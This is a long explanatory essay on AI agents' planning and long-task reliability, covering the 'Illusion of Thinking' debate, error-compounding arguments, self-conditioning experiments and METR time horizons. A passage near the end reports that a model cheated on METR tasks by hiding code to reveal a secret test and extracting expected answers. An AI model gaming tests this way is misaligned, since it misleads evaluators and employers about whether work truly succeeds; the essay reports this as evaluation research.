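Recognising that no plan exists may be harder for a model than finding one. When Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 problems to make them impossible, o1-preview identified 27 as impossible and produced full plans for 54. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a related weakness in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly better at judging which situations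 could be reached at all or what every successful plan would have to pass through. Nobody has shown that the largest models share this weakness. It would matter at work, where planners need to warn early if a deadline can't be met.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the most widely discussed argument that reasoning models fail once problems become hard enough. The paper compared pairs of similar models, one with long written reasoning and one without, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. It tested them on four puzzles that could be made harder one piece at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, Blocksworld and River Crossing.

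On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, both kinds of model scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning delays this collapse but doesn't prevent it. They also reported that, past some level of difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

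Alex Lawsen objected in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he credits to Claude Opus, that the test confused reasoning with typing. The Tower of Hanoi shows why. To move n discs, a player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves needed,

M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

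Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. At about ten tokens a move, the answers grow like this:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Suppose a model can write at most 65,536 tokens, the reasoning limit that Corrêa and colleagues give for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can list the solution for 12 discs but not for 13, however good it is at the puzzle. If it writes out the moves in its reasoning and again in its answer, and both count towards the limit, it can only reach 11. Doubling the limit adds one disc. A score of zero on 15 discs therefore doesn't show whether the model can plan.

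Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, several pairs, each an actor and the actor's agent, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reran the test on solvable cases only, states that a boat for three people can take at most five pairs across. Apple's team used a three-person boat for more than five pairs and counted the resulting failures against the models.

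Neither objection explains the whole result. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings. Output limits can't explain that, since 11 crossings fit in a few lines. The puzzle also requires little search. By the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), three pairs and a boat have only 2⁷, or 128, possible arrangements, and the rules forbid many of those. So the models of early 2025 did have trouble with a short puzzle in which every step had to respect an awkward constraint. But every model's fall to zero as the puzzles grew was due in good part to the design of the test.

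### Sliding tiles and empty corridors

Later tests had answers short enough to write down but still did not let the models use tools. One used the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. In November 2025 four models tried it with various kinds of prompting and feedback. Even when an outside program supplied the legal moves at each turn, none of them solved a puzzle. They failed mostly because they lost track of where the tiles were, and because they went in loops or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

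*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the need for search. It uses a simplified version of Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck against a wall. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction the right number of times. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b could solve short corridors, but their accuracy fell steeply once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

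Monti and colleagues' analysis supports one of their own explanations, that the models miscounted the squares, better than their description of the result as a limit on forward planning. A corridor offers no choices to plan, so the failure lies in reading the map and keeping count, or more broadly in execution. They also looked for the drop in reasoning effort that Apple's team had reported and didn't find it. On long corridors the models often wrote more, repeating the same move until they ran out of tokens.

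The 8-puzzle is better evidence, because it does require search. But the result covers four models from 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved much larger puzzles, also without tools. That makes it hard to treat the failure as a permanent limit of language models.

### Choosing what looks best now

In the Blocksworld example, stacking B on C immediately looked like progress but was a mistake. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning inherently leads to this kind of mistake. They treat a reasoning model as what computer scientists call a greedy policy, a system that scores each available action by how good it looks at the moment and takes the one with the highest score.

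Suppose one door offers a prize of 1 and leads to an empty room, while another offers nothing and leads to a room with a prize of 100. The greedy agent takes the 1, and its loss grows without limit as the hidden prize gets larger. An agent that keeps several candidate routes but ranks them by immediate score can still miss the hidden prize, because enough attractive doors will push the good one off its list. An agent that looks one room ahead finds the larger prize. Wang and colleagues prove general versions of all three results.

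The proofs assume that the score can ignore the future. If each action's score reflected all its consequences, the greedy choice would be the best one. For example, a chess player who sees at a glance that a sacrifice wins chooses greedily and still finds the best move. So the theorems don't settle whether a trained model's scores take the future into account, which is an empirical question.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions that require following several links through a database of facts. When the model chose one step at a time, it often got the first link wrong and rarely recovered. When the researchers forced the correct first step, the different methods of choosing steps did equally well, so the early mistakes caused most of the failures. They then built FLARE, a scaffold that simulates where each action might lead, uses the results to choose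 one action, takes it, and plans again from the new position. With FLARE, the small model often did better than GPT-4o did with ordinary reasoning.

That is a good reason to add explicit look-ahead to a weak model, but it gives little reason to think that written reasoning can never amount to planning. A model that writes "if I stack B on C now, A is trapped" and then considers another move has looked ahead. Reinforcement learning can reward this habit. Wang and colleagues grant that such training builds long-term considerations into the model, but object that it gives the agent no way to revise an early commitment during the task. This objection is stronger for an agent that has already acted, for example by sending an email, than for one that is still thinking.

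### One system suggests, another checks

Kambhampati's group proposed an alternative, LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and other programs check them. The model writes a candidate plan, then a set of programs called critics each check it against one kind of requirement and report any errors. The model tries again, and the loop continues until the plan passes every check or the process reaches a preset limit.

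Any plan the loop accepts is correct by the critics' standards, even if the model guessed it. But the loop may not produce a plan at all, because the model may never suggest a good one. Valmeekam and colleagues report that the loop solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems with ordinary language models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group also applied it to o1 and concluded that reasoning models are much better at suggesting plans but still need checking. Monti and colleagues cite earlier work in which o1-preview solved about 10 to 12% of Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43% in a similar arrangement.

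Later results support the proposal better than they support the claim that models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and without a checker a user couldn't have told which ones. Checkers are easy to write for Blocksworld, and a programmer's tests serve a similar purpose for some kinds of software, but nobody can write a program that confirms a plan for opening a shop will work. Kambhampati and colleagues allow for human critics, but an AI system that needs a person to check each plan replaces less of that person's job.

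### Whether running a search program counts as planning

An agent with tools can solve most of these puzzles more easily by writing the problem in a formal language and passing it to a planner, or by writing and running its own search program. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the PlanBench problems in about a quarter of a second each. People disagree about whether the language model has planned anything when it does this.

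Kambhampati and colleagues describe models in this role as "glorified translators". The solver does the searching, so its success is little evidence of what the model can do. They also think the arrangement wastes models' strengths and is limited by the solver, since many real problems can't be expressed in its language. Lawsen, by contrast, wants tests to accept different forms of answer, so that they separate understanding an algorithm from carrying it out. Writing a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi shows at least as much understanding as making a thousand moves by hand.

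The Tower of Hanoi is a slightly misleading example because its solution is a well-known procedure, so a model that writes the program may only have remembered it. A general search program, by contrast, finds a plan that neither the model nor the programmer knew in advance. The search happens outside the network, but somebody had to see that the problem called for a search, describe the problem correctly and choose a method that would finish in time. When a person does this with scheduling software, we normally say that they planned the schedule.

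Switching the tools off makes sense for a scientist who wants to know what a network can compute, but an employer has no more reason to do it than to test an accountant without a spreadsheet. An agent that always calls a planner when it needs one would be able to do the long-term planning required in any job whose problems a planner can handle.

The difficulty is in describing the problem. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planner for the Sokoban corridors and a correct description of the game's rules, so the model only had to describe the map. Accuracy improved modestly. The model made only seven syntax errors in 320 runs. Most of its failures came from syntactically valid descriptions that gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong puzzle. In most jobs the agent would also have to describe the rules.

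## Carrying out a plan without accumulating errors

An agent that has found a good plan still has to get through it. Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that language models can't do this at length because they are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time. He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

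(1 − e)ⁿ

Yann LeCun argued that if each token has an independent probability e of making an answer wrong, an answer of n tokens has a probability of (1 − e)^n of being correct. This probability shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and his slide called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In earlier posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he accepted that training can reduce e but said it can't eliminate the problem.

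### What the formula implies

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a job. Write p for the chance of getting one step right. The chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ, and it falls to one half when n·ln p = ln 0.5, so

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For an 80% chance of success, replace 0.5 with 0.8.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
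| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent with 99% accuracy at each step would fail at nearly two-thirds of 100-step jobs. It would complete a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts.

The table also supports a more hopeful argument, made by Sinha, Arun and colleagues in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps an agent can complete. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% gives one doubling, the next takes only another quarter of a percentage point, and the one after that an eighth. Progress can therefore seem to have nearly stopped on single-step tests while the length of job that models can finish keeps doubling.

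### Constant risk and permanent errors

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions what goes into it. The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

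Independence between errors matters less than it seems to, because the same formula applies with or without it. Let eᵢ be the chance of an error at step i if every earlier step was right. The chance of getting all n steps right is then (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). As n grows, this product goes to zero if the risk stays constant, but it may not if the risk falls. Suppose the first step has no risk, and the risk is 1/4 at the second step, 1/9 at the third, 1/16 at the fourth and so on. The chance of success then stays above one half, however long the job is. Nobody has shown that agents' risk falls this fast, but it could well fall somewhat. For example, once a programmer has settled a program's design, much of the remaining code follows from it.

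The assumption that mistakes can't be repaired is the weakest. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, points out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. LeCun could answer that such a text never left the set of correct answers, since it ended in one. The formula would then still hold, but e would be the chance of a mistake that the model never repairs. That may be far smaller than the chance of a mistake, and nobody can calculate it from how often the model makes mistakes.

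Miranda suggests modelling an agent as either on or off track, with some chance of getting back on track at each step, and testing whether this model fits real systems better than pⁿ does. He gives no results yet. In such a model, as in Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem, the chance of being on track levels off instead of falling to zero.

### An experiment on execution alone

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether accuracy per step really does stay constant. In most tasks, an agent can fail because it lacks knowledge, because it chose a bad plan, or because it slipped while carrying out a good one. They designed a task that leaves only slips. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one or more of the words, and it has to look up their values and add them to a running total. The dictionary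 supplies all the knowledge and the list of words is the plan. Here are two turns with two words each:

| Words | Values | Correct running total |
|---|---|---|
| alarm, coach | 88, −31 | 57 |
| doubt, cable | −64, −32 | −39 |

Open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families first received one word a turn and were allowed no written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

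The models struggled to keep track of a changing quantity while doing something else. They could look up values or add numbers almost perfectly when either was the whole task. When they received numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their totals became slightly inaccurate over time, and having to look up the numbers as well made this much worse. Larger models lasted many more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

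### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models also became less accurate as they went on, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each update by whether it followed from the model's previous total, which kept one early mistake from making every later answer wrong. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline.

To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained either no errors or a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured each model's accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, small models still did worse than at the start, so length itself does some harm. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the history contained more errors.

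Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. If so, LeCun's formula is too optimistic about such models, because it doesn't account for one error raising the risk of the next.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or they may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their thinking from earlier turns. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

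The researchers then asked how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Constant accuracy per step that would give this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
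| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 got 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their accuracy per step differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The counts are rough because Sinha and colleagues ran each of these models only 20 to 50 times. A network can in principle add a list of numbers all at once, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of small matrices, which are harder to multiply that way. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped a great deal.

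The experiment is good evidence about why long tasks fail, although it tested models from 2025 and an agent with tools would do the sum in one line of code. Sinha and colleagues apply it to Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which models followed the correct solution for many moves before going wrong. That looks more like an error in execution than an inability to plan. Execution also improved with model size and with training to reason, which are both part of current methods. So at least this part of the weakness on long tasks doesn't seem to require a breakthrough.

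The importance of self-conditioning in real work is harder to judge. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs annotated by other researchers and judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a text simulation of household chores. They warn that such judgements are subjective. An agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be copying its own past behaviour, or it may be unable to generate a better approach.

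### The half-life model

Outside such experiments, nobody can easily count the steps in a task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), used time instead. Working from METR's data, he proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute that a task would take a human expert, much as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decaying. If T₅₀ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

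S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

T₅₀ is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 · T₅₀

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to what a constant half-life would predict, given the noise in the data. If the half-life doubled every seven months, as METR's horizons were doing then, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

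Ord also noticed that people don't fit the constant-risk model. The humans who attempted METR's tasks succeeded at about half of those that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant, they would have succeeded at less than 1% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but his formula gives 0.4%), but they managed more than 20%. People may be better than language models at repairing earlier mistakes. But METR's curve for humans also pools people of different ability, and the most able account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer. This would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant risk.

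In February 2026 Ord withdrew the claim for agents as well. A reanalysis of METR's data had convinced him that their risk also declines, as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. It used the Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the half-life model:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimate of k for humans was 0.37, while the estimates for agents were mostly about 0.6 and changed little from older models to newer ones. Agents had improved because their risk had shrunk at every point in the task.

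### The figures for Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, allows a rough check. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, citing the business professor Ethan Mollick. Taking the first figure as exactly 16 hours, the two models predict the following:

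| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (k = 1) | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Falling risk (k = 0.6) | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Reported | 3 hours 6 minutes | none |

The ratio between the reported horizons is at most 0.19, well below the 0.32 that a constant risk implies. This suggests that the risk falls during a task, though one model is weak evidence. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% figure is very uncertain. METR also gets both horizons from a single fitted curve, and a slightly different slope would change the ratio.

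The gap, if real, could arise because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others of the same length, rather than because the agent gets more reliable as it works. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest such differences in difficulty. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of every task, fewer than one in ten of these tasks would have had the same result all six times. A half-life might still describe each task separately, but the half-lives would have to differ enormously.

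The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. An 80% horizon between two and 30 minutes, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, could therefore change a lot after a tiny change in success rates. Both figures for Mythos are above that range, so this is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

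The 99% column matters most to an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it is also the least certain. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the one given by the type of curve METR uses, and that we can't tell from the data which is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

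### How agents recover

All of these curves describe how often agents fail, and agents can lower that rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Regular checks can keep errors from accumulating. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about one chance in 1,024 of finishing a 690-step job without an error if it works straight through. If the job is instead divided into ten stretches of 69 steps, with a test after each, the agent can go back to the last good version and repeat a stretch whenever it fails a test. Each stretch takes two attempts on average, so the agent completes the whole job correctly with about twice the work.

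Programmers and coding agents already work this way, using automatic tests and saved versions. But the calculation assumes a perfect test. If the test misses one bad stretch in ten, the chance that the finished job is entirely correct drops to 39%. Over a long job, the quality of the checks can therefore matter more than the agent's accuracy.

Repeating a stretch of work also helps only if the agent might do better next time. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, and trying them again in the same way would probably not have helped. The agent needs new information, such as an error message that shows where the program broke, or a different approach.

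Where no automatic test exists, a model can check the work, but asking a model to check its own work as it goes is not very effective. When Sinha and colleagues prompted models to verify their running total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows and their performance collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only a little. Removing older turns from the context helped much more, although this works only if the latest total contains everything the model needs.

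These results favour giving the check to a separate critic, a fresh copy of the model that sees the instructions and the finished work but none of the earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, but other researchers have tried a critic on freelance projects. The critic has the same training as the agent, so if the agent misread an ambiguous instruction, the critic may well misread it in the same way. It has a better chance of catching the mistake if it runs the program, measures the drawing or asks the client, because it then has information that the agent lacked.

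Some mistakes can't be fixed even when someone catches them. An agent can restore yesterday's version of a program, but it can't unsend an email to a customer, and it may never recover a payment to the wrong supplier. For steps like these, LeCun's formula is close to right, because each one has to succeed the first time. Employers who worry about new staff making such mistakes usually have someone approve these steps in advance. They can do the same with an agent, though this takes up that person's time.

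## How long a task AI agents can finish

To finish a long task, an agent must make a plan, carry it out and fix its mistakes. METR's time horizon measures the combined result and has become the best-known evidence that agents can complete long tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The group behind *AI 2027* has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

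### From task times to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it released in January 2026 has 228, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with complete instructions, and a program can score the result.

METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. They get extra money for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. If nobody has tried the task, or nobody has succeeded,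 a researcher estimates its length.

Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR records the rest as passes or failures. It then fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the curve gives the chance of success as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fit estimates h, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of successes for each failure. For a task of length t, the odds are (h / t)^β.

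Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones, so h^β = 4 and (h / 16)^β = 1/4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^β = 16. That makes β equal to 1 and h equal to 4, so the agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, although it never attempted a four-hour task. The 80% horizon is the length at which P(t) = 0.8:

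T₈₀ = h · (1/4)^(1/β) = 1 hour

No curve fits real data exactly, so METR picks the one that makes the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

### The record since 2019

In METR's first data, released in March 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last row is METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

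| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
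| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

The January revision left the doubling time for the whole period unchanged at 196 days, which means the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year. For models since 2023 the doubling time was 131 days, or nearly sevenfold growth in a year, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days, or 17-fold growth. Forecasts therefore differ greatly depending on which period's doubling time they use.

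Some of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but acknowledges that they may measure a slightly different trend.

Fithian's finding about tasks of two to 30 minutes also means that extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The chart therefore overstates the improvement from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025. This problem doesn't affect the growth since then, all of which is above 30 minutes.

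Forecasters who followed the trend have recently guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Comparing this with the older figures is risky because the tasks changed, but a working week is about 40 hours, the higher of Cotra's two figures.

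### Why the old tasks stopped working

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length, including some that the agent can't do. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimates for the other 26.

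With so little data on long tasks, doing better on easy tasks can lower an agent's measured horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of one-minute tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. A curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 21 hours. If the agent had succeeded at 99% of the one-minute tasks and still 60% of the eight-hour tasks, the curve would fall more steeply and cross 50% at about 14.5 hours.

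Something like this happened with Opus 4.6. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR changed the model's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The note also tried other reasonable changes:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
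| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row excludes publicly available tasks, which a developer might have trained on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning research problems that Opus 4.6 did very well on, so a few tasks can change the result by hours.

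Errors in task lengths can make the best models' horizons come out too long. METR's analysis suggests that one person in five takes more than three times or less than a third of a task's true length, and that researchers' estimates are worse. If the lengths are this noisy, the tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated them. METR is very uncertain how much correcting for this would shorten the horizons, and can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

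Other errors make the estimated horizons too short. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, but a task that some experts fail is presumably harder than those times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. It also found that the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another.

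The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times were overestimated by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, METR may have used stronger experts for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check this.

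These criticisms matter a lot for judging whether Opus 4.6 can do a particular day's work, but less for predicting where agents are heading. Even the lowest figure in the table is only slightly less than half of METR's estimate, and at a doubling time of 131 days, the difference amounts to about five months of progress.

Longer test tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the tasks are ready, the best models may be too capable for them to measure. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, it could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do.

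Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the contents of a secret test. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Counting such runs as failures could underrate a model that might have done the tasks honestly, but an employer who asked for working software wouldn't count them as successes.

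### What the hours refer to

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon doesn't spend 16 hours on a task. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually, and they need to look up less.

A task counts as long only if its hours belong to one connected piece of work. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Success at such tasks is therefore evidence of some ability to keep track of a problem and revise a plan, although the score doesn't separate this ability from knowledge of programming.

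The people in METR's comparison are new to the project, like a freelancer or someone in their first week. They spend part of their time learning what an established employee already knows. A repair that takes a newcomer eight hours might take the programmer who maintains the system one or two, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a full day of that programmer's work.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They rarely involve other people, and a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their results dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which code can pass even if a colleague would refuse to use it.

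Agents fail half of their attempts at tasks on the 50% horizon, and few employers would accept that failure rate from an unsupervised agent. But a few faulty tasks could spoil a measurement of the 99% horizon. If 2% of the tasks in a set were faulty, a perfect agent would score 98% and would appear to have no 99% horizon.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure how far METR's results are from ordinary work by comparing the horizons that METR's trend implies with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he puts the implied horizons at 33 times what OpenAI sees on its own research tasks and 41 times what Google sees. METR didn't measure these implied horizons directly. Naam takes them from an estimate that converts models' scores on a general capability index into hours, so an error in that conversion would also affect his ratios.

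OpenAI's own figures, which need no conversion, also suggest that agents handle shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a post from November 2026, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Recent models succeed about as often on METR tasks that would take a person a week. Part of the gap is probably because OpenAI's staff know their projects, so a task that takes them three hours would take longer for the newcomers METR bases its times on. That is unlikely to explain all of a more than tenfold gap. However, the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed has doubled from 23% in March, so agents are getting better at real work too.

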